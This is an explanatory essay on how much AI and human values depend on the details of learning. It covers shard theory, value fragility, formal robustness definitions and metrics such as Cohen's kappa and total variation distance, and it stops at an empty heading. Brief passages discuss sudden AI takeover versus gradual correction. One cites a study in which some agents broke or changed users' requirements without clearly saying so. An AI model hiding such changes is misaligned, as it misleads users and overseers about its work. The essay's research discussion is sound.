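# Measuring whether two learners have the same values when testing how much values depend on the details of learning

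## The dispute over whether values survive changes in learning

People and AI systems both learn at least some of their values. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about how much those values depend on the details of learning. Some expect a wide range of learning processes to produce roughly the same values, while others expect a small change in the process to produce different ones. The answer matters for teaching machines humane values, because a machine will never learn exactly as a child does. The dispute is hard to settle because neither side usually says when two minds count as having the same values.

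Different tests of whether two learners have the same values may give different answers. For example, a laboratory could train two language models on the same text and the same examples of good answers, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Identical twins who grew up together are a similar case. They share genes, parents and a school, but their brains did not wire themselves identically, and they did not live through the same days in the same order. One could test either pair by asking both members a hundred questions about right and wrong and counting the matches. One could also put them in a situation neither has met, let them think for a year before testing them, or give each of them a great deal of power and compare the results.

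A *learner* is a person or an AI system that got its values at least partly through learning. *Learning details* are features of the learning process that can change while the lessons stay the same, such as the seed, the order of the data, the training algorithm, or the wiring of a brain. A *measure* is a rule that turns two learners' responses or preferences into a number representing how similar their values are. *Sensitivity* is how much learners' values differ, on a stated measure, after a stated change in how they learned, and *robustness* is low sensitivity.

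### Values, as opposed to knowledge, skill and style

A learner's values are what it favours and acts for. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope said that values are evident both in which plans come to mind and in how the learner chooses between them. As an example of the first, someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear.

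Filan objected that habit and ease, which hardly seem like values, also affect which plans come to mind. Pope answered that people endorse some parts of how they plan but would give up others. For example, a programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would happily take a pill that reversed the order, but would still want to remain a good person.

This gives a rough way to distinguish values from other things a learner picks up. Twins may both want to save a choking stranger when only one of them knows how. Two models may both treat a certain lie as wrong, though one answers in a sentence and the other in four paragraphs. A nurse and a con artist can be equally good at reading a frightened face but have different values. A measure that doesn't separate values from skill and manner will count differences in skill or manner as differences in values, and will miss real differences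 in values.

### How training works, and what a seed changes

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word in a huge body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The resulting model can draw on a great deal of knowledge and continue a text in almost anyone's voice. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples, training it to imitate good answers to sample requests. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

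Chance affects every stage of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, names two main ways a random seed can affect fine-tuning, by setting the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. Reinforcement learning adds another, because the model chooses its practice answers partly at random. A different seed leads to different answers, and so to different rewards from the same data.

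*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports an experiment close to the opening case. The experimenters kept the training examples fixed, reran every later stage of training under three seeds, and scored the models on their agreement with Democratic political positions. For all three base models tested, models that had gone through preference optimisation varied less between seeds than models fine-tuned on examples. So even with one measure and one kind of change, how much the seed mattered depended on the stage of training.

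Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare models' predictions word by word. If one model gives the next word *w* the probability *p(w)* and the other gives it *q(w)*, the divergence is the sum over all words of *p(w)* log(*p(w)*/*q(w)*), which is zero when the predictions match exactly. During training, the predictions of models with different seeds first converged sharply, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models. This reconvergence was faster in larger models.

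Agreement was also higher for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. This is a reason to be cautious about treating average agreement as a measure of shared values. Words like "the" and "of" make up so much of any text that two models can match closely on average and still differ on the one word that decides whether the answer is yes or no.

### The case that values are robust

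Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022 as an account of where human values come from. On their view, the genome specifies a learning system and some simple reward circuits, such as one for the taste of sugar, but not finished values. When a baby drinks juice, the taste triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts came just before. The baby then becomes inclined to go for juice in similar situations. "Shards" are inclinations like this one, which particular contexts activate. Reward shapes them without becoming the thing the person wants, and Pope points out that few people would accept brain surgery that left them convinced everything was going well.

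Shard theory holds that value formation depends heavily on the path of experience and relatively little on architecture, meaning the design of the learning machine. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion of how the theory has aged, lists both claims among the theory's main theses. In a strong version, two large networks with quite different designs should end up with qualitatively similar values if they saw the same data in the same order.

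Defenders of the theory say that the brain's wiring has little further effect on values if rewards and abilities are held fixed. Critics have asked about a child with a dog's brain, who would surely grow up to want different things. Defenders agree, because a dog's brain would reward different smells and tastes and would never learn to read, so the child would have different experiences to learn from. By the same reasoning, deafness should affect a person's values in the same way whether the fault lies in the ear or in the brain.

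This makes the two models in the opening case an awkward test. A new seed changes both the order of the data, which should matter if values depend on the path, and the starting weights, which are closer to the kind of thing that shouldn't matter. Pope leans towards thinking that values are stable under both changes. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, he writes that deep learning "just isn't that delicate" and cites a study in which image classifiers of different designs learned to recognise images in much the same order. That study is evidence about a skill, and preferences may not behave the same way.

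Pope's main evidence comes from people. The human brain is the most general learning system anyone has been able to observe forming values, and there are billions of cases. Pope argues that when evidence is scarce, the available evidence should count for a lot, and for more than intuitions about all possible minds. Some of the cases are natural experiments. Blind people miss a large part of the usual human training data, and evolution probably never tuned the brain for blindness, yet he finds their morals hardly different from those of sighted people. He also says that people who have lived with a single brain hemisphere since shortly after birth are "behaviorally" pretty much identical to everyone else. He concludes that human values are "actually pretty robust" to changes in the learning process.

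I would expect most readers to accept the observation about blind people. How far it carries is less clear. A blind child has human reward circuits and human parents, and hears the same praise and scolding as a sighted sibling, so a great deal stays fixed while one channel goes missing. Genes complicate the picture too. Filan brought up twins who grow up in different families and still resemble each other in many preferences, and Pope replied that his first guess for any trait is about half genes and half environment, with the genes working mostly through the reward circuits. (The psychologist Geoffrey Miller takes the heritability of values, the share of the differences among people that goes with genetic differences, as evidence against shard theory.)

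Pope also uses more than one standard of sameness. He compares blind and sighted people by how they behave. For AI, he says a system need not reproduce anyone's values exactly, as long as its values are close enough that it does not kill everybody. Nearly all humans meet that standard, but elsewhere in the interview he says that humans are very different from each other, which is also true by a finer standard.

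### The case that values are fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* contains the best-known statement of the opposing view, that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He asks the reader to imagine a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom. Such a mind might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want to feel that it had discovered something or helped a friend, without caring whether it had. Yudkowsky says there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but he does not say this of every value.

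He also disputes the view that any successful mind would have to get bored. A mind that maximises something needs to explore, since it may not have found the best option yet. But it needs to explore only as much as improves its results, and can then spend nearly all its time on the best option it has found. On this account, the human desire for steady novelty for its own sake is one particular product of evolution.

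In reply to the general picture, Pope argues that what a person values varies with the situation, so any written list of their values is a small sample and will leave out something vital. A learner with broad values would probably give some weight to whatever the list missed, but it might also value things people would hate.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment begins with a mind that already lacks a piece of human value. It gives no reason to think that a new seed or architecture would remove that piece. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to give one, using kindness as an example. Humans plausibly model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. If so, they represent someone else's pain in a form that their own pain system can already process, so thinking about it hurts. An AI might have nothing that corresponds neatly to pain,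 but several separate parts that together perform the functions pain has in people. It could learn an accurate model of a suffering person without being motivated to help.

Soares does not claim to be certain of this story about empathy. He argues that however human minds work, a machine built differently is liable to draw a different lesson from the same rewards. Kindness can also vary in how far one takes up another's aims, how long one's patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating one resents. And kindness was only one solution to the problem our ancestors faced, since a reputation for honesty can also win allies. These are arguments about mechanism, not backed by measurements. Soares also worries that reflection would undo whatever kindness an AI did learn, which is even harder to check.

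This side of the dispute compares values by the future that each mind would bring about, not by behaviour. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, and might leave people no share of the future. This standard is severe, because two humans who differ in a single value might also, with unlimited power, build worlds that the other would find close to worthless. No one has had such power, so this possibility is untested even for twins.

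So Pope and Yudkowsky could both be right. Changes in learning might leave values nearly the same on every behavioral test, but the small differences that remain might still ruin the outcome once a learner has enough power to act on them.

### Four candidate measures

*Behavioural agreement* is how often two learners give similar answers or make similar choices on ordinary questions and tasks. Pope relies on it when he compares people with one brain hemisphere to people with two.

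*Agreement in novel situations* is how often two learners make the same choice in situations that differ from those they learned from. An agent that has always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze seems to be seeking cheese until someone moves the cheese and the agent still goes to the corner.

*Agreement under reflection* is how similar two learners' judgements are after each has had more information, more arguments and more time to resolve its own conflicts. One participant in the forum discussion of shard theory thinks the theory describes current models fairly well, but expects it to fail at about this point, as systems become smarter and more coherent.

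*Outcome loss* is how much worse the other learner's chosen outcome is than the one the first learner would have chosen, judged by the first learner's values. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind with nearly all human values still chooses an endlessly repeated experience, which is a very large loss by human values.

An invented case shows how the four differ. Two assistants, A and B, plan people's free time. Both favour enjoyment and, more weakly, learning new things, but only A wants variety for its own sake. They learned from ordinary weeks, in which films finish their run and friends are busy, so the best plan for tonight was nearly always different from last night's. On a hundred ordinary requests, they give the same plan 98 times. On a hundred requests from a simulated town where nothing closes or sells out, they give the same plan 60 times, because B keeps booking the same excellent dinner.

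Suppose A and B each spend a month with novels, psychology and the complaints of bored people. B notices that its repeated dinners leave no room for learning, starts to favor variety, and matches A on 97 of the hundred requests from the simulated town. But if, before that month, someone had put B in charge of the next ten thousand years, it would have picked the best day it could find and replayed it. A might rate that future at 2, against 100 for the one A would have chosen, a loss of 98. And if B had instead settled the conflict by giving up on learning, the month would have left it further from A than before.

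## Stating what is varied and what would count as a difference

Planners A and B chose the same plan for 98 of 100 ordinary requests, but for only 60 of 100 in the simulated town. Two people who accept these results could still disagree about whether the planners share the same values, with one citing the 98 as evidence that they do and the other citing the 60 as evidence that they don't.

Engineers avoid this kind of confusion by specifying what a claim of robustness covers. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) ask for the system, the property that should hold steady, the changes it should withstand, and some measure of what holding steady means. A system can be robust to one change and fragile to another. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup flight computer in case the main one failed, but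 on the first flight both computers were running the same faulty software, and both failed shortly after launch.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a similar definition for machine learning. They call the thing that should stay stable the target, the thing that changes the modifier, the range of changes the domain, and the permitted movement the tolerance. The target *T* is robust to the modifier *M* if, for every setting *m* in the domain, changing *M* to *m* moves *T* by no more than the tolerance. The domain must be limited because hardly anything stays stable under every possible change. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

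Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, adopts this definition. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, groups the definition's parts under two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

### The four blanks in a claim about values

Anyone who claims that values are robust needs to state what changed in the learning process, by how much, what measure was used to compare the resulting values, and how large a gap counts as a difference. Most claims in the dispute omit some of these. When Pope calls human values "actually pretty robust", he gives examples of changes but no measure and no gap. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that the objectives an AI ends up with, once it has resolved its internal conflicts, are "quite sensitive" to details. This suggests agreement under reflection as the measure, but it doesn't indicate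 how large a change in the details has to be or how far the objectives would move.

Once all four blanks are filled, we can test the claim by drawing many pairs of learners whose training differs by a change from the chosen set, such as all changes of seed. For each pair, we compute the distance *d(V1, V2)*, where *V1* and *V2* are the two learners' values as the chosen measure records them. Values are robust, in this one sense, if the average distance over the pairs is no greater than a threshold *t*.

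The researcher has to fix *t* before seeing the data. Otherwise, if twins disagree on 12 questions out of 100, readers can differ over whether the twins' values are nearly identical or very different. One way to choose *t* is to use a gap that people already understand, such as half the average distance between strangers from the same town.

Using an average is also a choice, and it is less strict than Freiesleben and Grote's requirement that the target stay within tolerance for every change in the domain. Suppose that 99 pairs of models each disagree on 1 percent of questions, and that one pair disagrees on 90 percent. The average is just under 2 percent, so the models pass a 2 percent threshold despite that one pair. A developer who wants to know what a typical retraining will do can use the average. Someone about to give a single model a great deal of power should also check how often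 a pair's disagreement exceeds some higher limit.

### Grace, Turner and Wentworth on what fragility means

The researcher Katja Grace began an online exchange about these blanks by asking how fragile human value is. In the usual examples, a person writes down what a good future contains and forgets something vital, such as boredom or consciousness. Grace expected a system that learned from examples to make smaller errors. Someone describing a face from scratch might leave out the nostrils, but a network trained on many faces is unlikely to.

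She also doubted that everything would be lost if a description differed even slightly from what is truly good. That conclusion seemed to her to rest on a few examples in which a whole value is missing, and on the assumption that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI gained influence gradually, people could correct it, much as law and social pressure already restrain companies and individuals. The result would then depend on whether people corrected it as fast as its influence grew.

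John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that nobody had said what "distance" meant. Two accounts of human values that are close in an AI's representation of the world may be disastrously different to a person. Rohin Shah, another researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning distances, since it works for vision and speech, where simple hand-written rules would break. Wentworth accepted that image models given richer data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he did not expect the same for values and saw no way to check whether it had happened.

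About a year later, Turner reviewed the discussion and argued that people were defending and attacking different claims. Turner treated fragility as a measure of how much the worth of the outcome changes when the starting point changes. It therefore depends on what one changes and on what happens afterwards, which Turner called the dynamics. Disturbing the training of a system that is still learning human values is a different change from editing the goals of a finished one. The dynamics matter because the same flawed goals may do more harm in a system that always takes the highest-scoring option than in one that picks at random from the better options. Two people could agree on how far apart two sets of values are and still disagree about fragility if one imagines a sudden takeover and the other a slow transition with working safeguards.

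Wentworth thought this was basically right, but he wanted to keep the dynamics out of the question and proposed asking under which measures of distance human values are fragile. One person could work on that without knowing how AI will develop, and others could reuse the answer, because each scenario would have its own measure. If one AI suddenly took over, the relevant measure would probably depend on which outcomes that AI treats as similar. If many companies' AIs gradually came to run the economy, outcomes with similar profits might count as close.

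A bound that Turner mentions shows how much depends on the choice of distance. Let the distance *ε* between two sets of values be the largest gap between the scores they give to any one outcome. If a learner picks the best outcome by one set, the loss by the other set is at most 2*ε*, because the learner can overrate the outcome it picks and underrate the better one by at most *ε* each. Values that are close by this measure therefore always lead to close results. Planner A rated the future B chose 98 points below the one A chose, so if both score on the same scale, they must differ by at least 49 points about some outcome. This measure puts them far apart, even though they are very close when measured by their agreement on ordinary requests.

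Turner asked whether the dynamics could be left out, and Wentworth tried to formalize the problem. An agent chooses the action *X* that gives the highest expected value of *u(X)*, where *u* stands for its values. If a slightly different *u′* replaces *u*, the agent chooses *X′* instead, and the question is whether *u(X′)* is nearly as high as *u(X)*. To separate out the dynamics, Wentworth had the agent choose directly among states of the world, so that the dynamics only limited which states it could reach. Turner replied that this was basically the intended idea. They agreed on what to study, though Turner was unsure whether there were good theorems to find.

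Grace was right that the size of the effect is an empirical question, and that values with a small learned error may behave quite differently from values with a piece missing. Wentworth's distance belongs in the third blank, since "slightly different values" means nothing without it. Turner's dynamics belong there too if the measure compares outcomes. They aren't needed if it compares questionnaire answers, because whether two people's answers match doesn't depend on who later gains power.

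Like Yudkowsky's thought experiment about boredom, the exchange was mostly about what happens once values differ, not about whether a change in learning makes them differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) also addresses only what happens once values differ. It defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

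### The robust values hypothesis

A 2022 forum post combined several meanings of "robust" in its "robust values hypothesis". The author supposes that human values have a privileged core, roughly the part that people would be happy for an arbitrarily capable system to pursue. Around it is a "broad basin of attraction", a region of nearby values that would also be suitable to pursue. The core is natural, meaning that most algorithms able to learn efficiently about our universe would favour it. Values in the region remain suitable even when a system pursues them very hard. The author treats the size of the region, the naturalness of the core and how hard a system can pursue the values while they remain suitable as different dimensions of robustness, and asks readers to judge them together.

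These properties need not occur together. Nearly every learning algorithm might learn the same values, but those values might produce a terrible world if a powerful system pursued them. Or the safe region might be very large, but ordinary training might never reach it. A reader who says that values are not robust could be denying any of these properties, so two readers who say it may agree on very little.

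Unlike sensitivity, the hypothesis also depends on whether the learned values are good. If a hundred training runs all produced the same cruel AI, its values would be robust to the seed, but the runs would still count against the hypothesis. In the post, "suitable" can mean that pursuing the values would avoid an existential catastrophe or, more strongly, that fully informed people would be happy with the result.

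### What can vary

The first blank, what changed, can be filled in at least five ways. The smallest change is noise alone, such as a new random seed or small accidents of brain wiring. Pope compares a newborn's cortex to an untrained network. In the AXRP interview, he says the genome sets the cortex's structure at birth, but for the most part that structure holds little information about behaviour.

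Someone could also change the learning algorithm, which covers how experience adjusts the weights or synapses and when feedback arrives. For instance, a developer can add human preferences after pretraining or mix them in from the start. Pope thinks the second is closer to what the brain does, since its reward circuits work throughout life. A change of architecture alters the learner's design, such as the number of layers in a network or the layout of regions in a brain.

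An experiment can also vary the reward signal, which comes from an AI's scoring rule or a brain's reward circuits. Turner imagines a copy of a person that grew up with its brain's rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. He expects the two to get along mostly fine, and to settle on a future with bunnies in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. They would look very different on a questionnaire about animals, but might be close on a measure of how much each would dislike a future they had bargained over.

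Finally, the learner's experience or data can change. Changing the content changes what is taught, and changing the reward signal may too, but changing only the order does not. A study of learning details therefore has to hold the content and rewards fixed, or change them deliberately to produce a difference against which the effects of those details can be compared.

Real comparisons usually mix these kinds of change:

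| Comparison | What mainly differs | What stays the same, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | Noise and individual experience | Genes, home, brain design, reward circuits |
| Fraternal twins raised together | Noise, individual experience, and about half of the genes that vary among people | Home, overall brain design |
| People in two countries | Experience, including language, schooling, law and religion | Overall brain design, most of the reward circuits |
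| One AI training run repeated with a new seed | Noise, including data order | Data, algorithm, architecture, scoring rule |
| One AI architecture trained on different data | Data, and noise unless the seed is fixed | Algorithm, architecture, scoring rule |

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness by what would happen if someone intervened. Researchers can carry out such an intervention on an AI, but those who study people mostly have to use differences that arose naturally. Genetic differences between fraternal twins may affect what their brains reward, how quickly they learn and how other people treat them. If fraternal twins differ more than identical twins do, genes probably matter, but researchers can't tell from this comparison which of these effects are responsible.

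The size of a change is easier to compare within one kind of change than across kinds. Researchers can replace 1, 10 or 50 percent of the training examples and plot how the distance between the learners' values grows. But nobody has a common scale for replacing a tenth of the data and doubling the number of layers, so a claim that data matter more than architecture has to specify which data and which architectures.

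### Why agreement among people says little about larger changes

All the people in these comparisons have human brains, so comparing them reveals little about how much values depend on having one. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. When something hardly varies in a sample, the sample cannot show how much it matters. Someone who measured the boiling point of water in every kitchen in Amsterdam would learn almost nothing about the effect of altitude, because the city is nearly flat.

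Suppose the distance between two learners' values grows by half a point for each unit of difference in architecture. If people differ from each other by at most one unit, architecture adds at most half a point, too little for a questionnaire with a three-point error to detect. An AI 50 units away would differ by 25 points. Architecture might also have no effect within the human range and matter only outside it. In that case, even a perfect questionnaire given to every person alive would miss the effect.

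Pope accepts much of this. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he grants that human learning covers a tiny region of the space of possible minds, which greatly limits any conclusion about AI. But he argues that it is better evidence than evolution. Writers who expect AI to acquire strange goals often cite evolution because it selected people for reproduction and produced people who care about many other things. Pope replies that this happened only once, whereas billions of people have each learned their values with somewhat different brains, rewards and surroundings. He roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60 percent of the evidence about how training shapes an AI's values, evolution 4 percent, and fields such as economics and machine learning the rest. He later noted that he had shifted quite a lot towards current results in machine learning.

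He also replies more directly that developers train AI on data that people produced. If data shape a mind more than architecture does, human data could bring an AI close to human values despite a very different design. A summary of Pope's case in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* attributes the differences between machine learning systems to their training data, not to different kinds of learning. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, likewise argues that training data and procedure matter more than transistors, gradient descent and transformers, at least for a sufficiently capable AI. But he also lists the counter-argument that even large base models, which are the product of pretraining, are "pretty alien".

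This reply makes the gap between people and AI seem less daunting, but it doesn't extend the human evidence about architecture. Its claim that values are more sensitive to data than to design is a separate one that needs evidence from machines. Text is only part of what a child learns from, and Pope himself notes huge gaps between what language models learn from and what human brains learn to do. A model can also learn from human writing how people express pity without learning to act out of pity, so copying human behaviour in text may be easier than copying human preferences.

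Pope proposes having AI form values by a process as much like the human one as possible. He compares this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a painter's copy may also reproduce things nobody thought to ask for, such as the brush texture or the smell of the paint. The proposal is promising if the parts of the human process that developers can't copy have little effect on values. A laboratory could begin to check this by training two architectures on each of two bodies of text, then comparing the distance between the learners' values when only the architecture changes with the distance when only the text changes.

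### Two claims that could fail

A claim about people might be that the values of adult identical twins who grew up in the same home differ, on average, less than half as much as those of unrelated people of the same age, sex and country. Noise and individual experience vary between the twins, in the amounts ordinary family life produces. Each person rates 50 statements about right and wrong from 0 to 100, and the distance between two people is the average gap between their ratings. If the unrelated people differ by 24 points on average, an average distance of 12 or more between twins would refute the claim.

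For AI, a laboratory could take one base model and repeat all its later training 20 times, changing only the random seed. It would then give the models the same 500 dilemmas, all unlike the training examples, and record which of two actions each model chooses. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and one unusual model would affect 19 of them. The claim to test is that two models choose differently on at most 5 percent of the dilemmas on average, and that no pair does so on more than 15 percent. Exceeding either limit would refute the claim.

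## Scoring agreement on ordinary questions and choices

Testing the claims about twins and retrained models requires a list of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. To measure behavioural agreement, a researcher first chooses the items, which can be statements to rate, dilemmas with two options, or everyday tasks. The researcher then puts them to each learner separately, in the same wording, and reduces both sets of answers to a single number, called an index.

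### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the fraction of items on which two learners give the same answer. Planners A and B had 98 percent raw agreement on ordinary requests. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many items have an obvious answer.

Suppose two learners answer the same 100 yes/no questions about whether various acts are wrong. Each answers no to five questions, and the two sets of five don't overlap. They give the same answer to the other 90 questions, so their raw agreement is 90 percent, but they disagree about every act that either of them considers acceptable.

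*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two learners would reach by chance if each kept its own proportions of yes and no but scattered the answers at random. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the chance agreement, then

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

In the example, the probability that both say yes by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the probability that both say no is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 percent, slightly more than the learners' actual 90 percent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If three of each learner's five noes had fallen on the same questions, raw agreement would have risen only to 96 percent, but kappa would have risen to 0.58.

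*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how AI systems and people classify images, shows why kappa behaves this way. When there are two possible answers, *A* − *C* is twice the covariance between the two learners' answers, which is positive if one tends to say no when the other does. Because the study scores each answer as right or wrong, raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of the images, however different their mistakes. Kappa measures whether they tend to get the same images wrong. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images, kappa between people and AI systems ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

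If we add 900 easy questions to the original 100, such as whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour's well, and both learners say yes to all of them, raw agreement rises from 90 to 99 percent, although neither learner's values have changed. Kappa stays close to zero, at about −0.005.

Easy questions can still inflate kappa. Suppose two other learners each say no to half of 100 contested questions and agree on 60 of them, including 30 shared noes. Their kappa is 0.20. Adding 300 easy questions to which both say yes raises their raw agreement to 90 percent and their kappa to 0.54. Both learners now rarely say no, so chance would produce few shared noes, and the same 30 count for more. A researcher should therefore report the contested questions separately and pick them before seeing the learners' answers, for example by taking those on which strangers often disagree.

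Kappa also discounts some real agreement. The first two learners both condemned 90 acts, and if those included fraud and torture, they have something important in common despite a kappa of −0.05. When both learners say yes to everything, *C* is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined even though they agree completely. Neither index distinguishes a disagreement about murder from one about jumping a queue unless the researcher gives the questions different weights.

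### Distances between answer distributions

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and people waver too. A researcher can ask each question many times and compare how often each learner gives each answer. The *total variation distance* does this by adding up the differences between the two learners' proportions for every option, ignoring signs, and halving the sum:

*TV(p, q)* = ½ Σ |*p(x)* − *q(x)*|.

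The total variation distance between two learners' answers is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the learners never give the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compares several indices of similarity between models, includes a case in which one model gives an answer a probability of 99 percent and another gives it 65 percent. The total variation distance between them is 0.34, but they count as identical on an index that uses only each model's most probable answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare next-word predictions, also compares whole distributions. But it becomes infinite if one learner never gives an answer that the other sometimes gives, which makes it awkward to average over many questions.

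A distance between distributions does not measure whether individual answers match. If both learners say yes to a question half the time, the distance is 0, though they have only an even chance of agreeing on any one occasion. This is fine for a claim about tendencies, but pooling answers across questions can hide real disagreement. Suppose one learner says yes to the first 50 questions and no to the last 50, and the other does the reverse. Both say yes to half of the questions, so the distance between their pooled answers is 0, even though they disagree on every question. Computing the distance for each question and then averaging avoids this mistake.

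Pooling can still be useful for describing general habits. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, with a language model playing the user. Another model labelled every run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asked the user questions. They defined the similarity of two models as 1 minus the average total variation distance over the 23 aspects. The average similarity was 0.80 across all pairs and 0.93 among the GPT-5.6 models, but 0.77 among the Claude models, where Opus and Haiku differed a lot.

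Most of these aspects are working habits, but a few are closer to values. When a user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative, while Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without clearly saying so. This difference could reflect how much weight each model gives to being open with the user, but it counts no more toward the average than a difference in the use of decorative symbols.

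Counting actions also discards their order. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares agents partly by a distance between how often each agent takes each type of action. By this measure, an agent that asks permission and then deletes a file is identical to one that deletes the file and then asks. The paper therefore also uses finer measures of behaviour.

### Comparing priorities

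People often describe values as priorities, such as putting honesty before loyalty. *Spearman's rank correlation* compares two learners' rankings of the same list. If *d* is the difference between the ranks that the learners give to one value, and there are *n* values with no ties, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If two learners rank five values identically except that they swap the top two, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9, though a disagreement about the most important value will probably affect more decisions. Ranks also don't show how strongly a learner holds its preferences. Two learners can both rank honesty above loyalty even if one barely prefers it and the other would never give up any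 honesty for any amount of loyalty.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between values but ignores the scores' overall level and spread. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used it to compare ten language models. They took 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit and had two models write actions expressing each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, power and benevolence. They arranged the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each, then counted how often each model picked the actions for each value. The resulting ten-number profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

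This is weaker evidence that the models share their values than it appears, because a profile contains only totals. The two learners who each said no to five of 100 questions had identical totals, but they never said no to the same question. Similarly, two models could choose the security option equally often but in different situations. Raw agreement or kappa on the individual questions would show whether they did. The human profiles are also based on far fewer answers, a little over 100 per person, so chance affects them more.

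Averaging over learners hides even more disagreement. The average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the models, although some of those people had nearly opposite priorities to each other.

### The same value can mean different acts

Two learners can both rank equality first and still disagree about what it requires. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but supported gender equality less. In Turkey, people who valued equality more in the abstract were slightly less likely to support gender equality. A questionnaire that measures only how important equality is to people would count a Turkish and a Swedish respondent who gave it the same rating as agreeing, even if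 they disagreed about gender equality.

Hanel and colleagues call the concrete acts that people connect with a value its *instantiations*. In their first study, 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom described typical situations in which a value mattered and what people did in them. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, and each person answered questions on about four. Only seven examples in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India were common to at least half of the country's respondents. Two differences between countries were very large: 62 percent of Brazilians but only 3 percent of Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, and 57 percent of Britons but 6 percent of Indians connected creativity with art.

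The Indian answers were often short and hard to interpret, so part of these gaps may come from the method. Overall, answers varied so much within each country that clear differences between countries were hard to find. This variation also matters for twins and neighbours, since two people from the same town may attach different acts to the same word.

The second study tested whether people would recognise an act as an example of a value even if they had not thought of it themselves. Hanel and colleagues asked 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom to match acts to one of six values or answer "don't know". They counted an act as correctly matched only if significantly more people chose the intended value than the next most popular answer. Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 acts, Britons matched 110 of 137, and both groups matched the same 86. So the two groups mostly understood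 the values alike, even when they thought of different examples.

One exception was "living your own life and not following the crowd", for which 83 percent of Britons chose freedom and 84 percent of Brazilians chose self-discipline. Schwartz's theory treats these two values as opposed. A Briton and a Brazilian who both admired such a life would therefore disagree about the value behind it.

Two people can share a value and agree on what it means, yet still act differently. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) gives the example of two people driving their mothers to hospital in an emergency. Both act out of care for others, but one speeds and the other keeps to the limit to avoid injuring anyone. A study that compares two learners should therefore include both general ratings and specific acts, and report agreement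 on each separately.

### Stated values and actions

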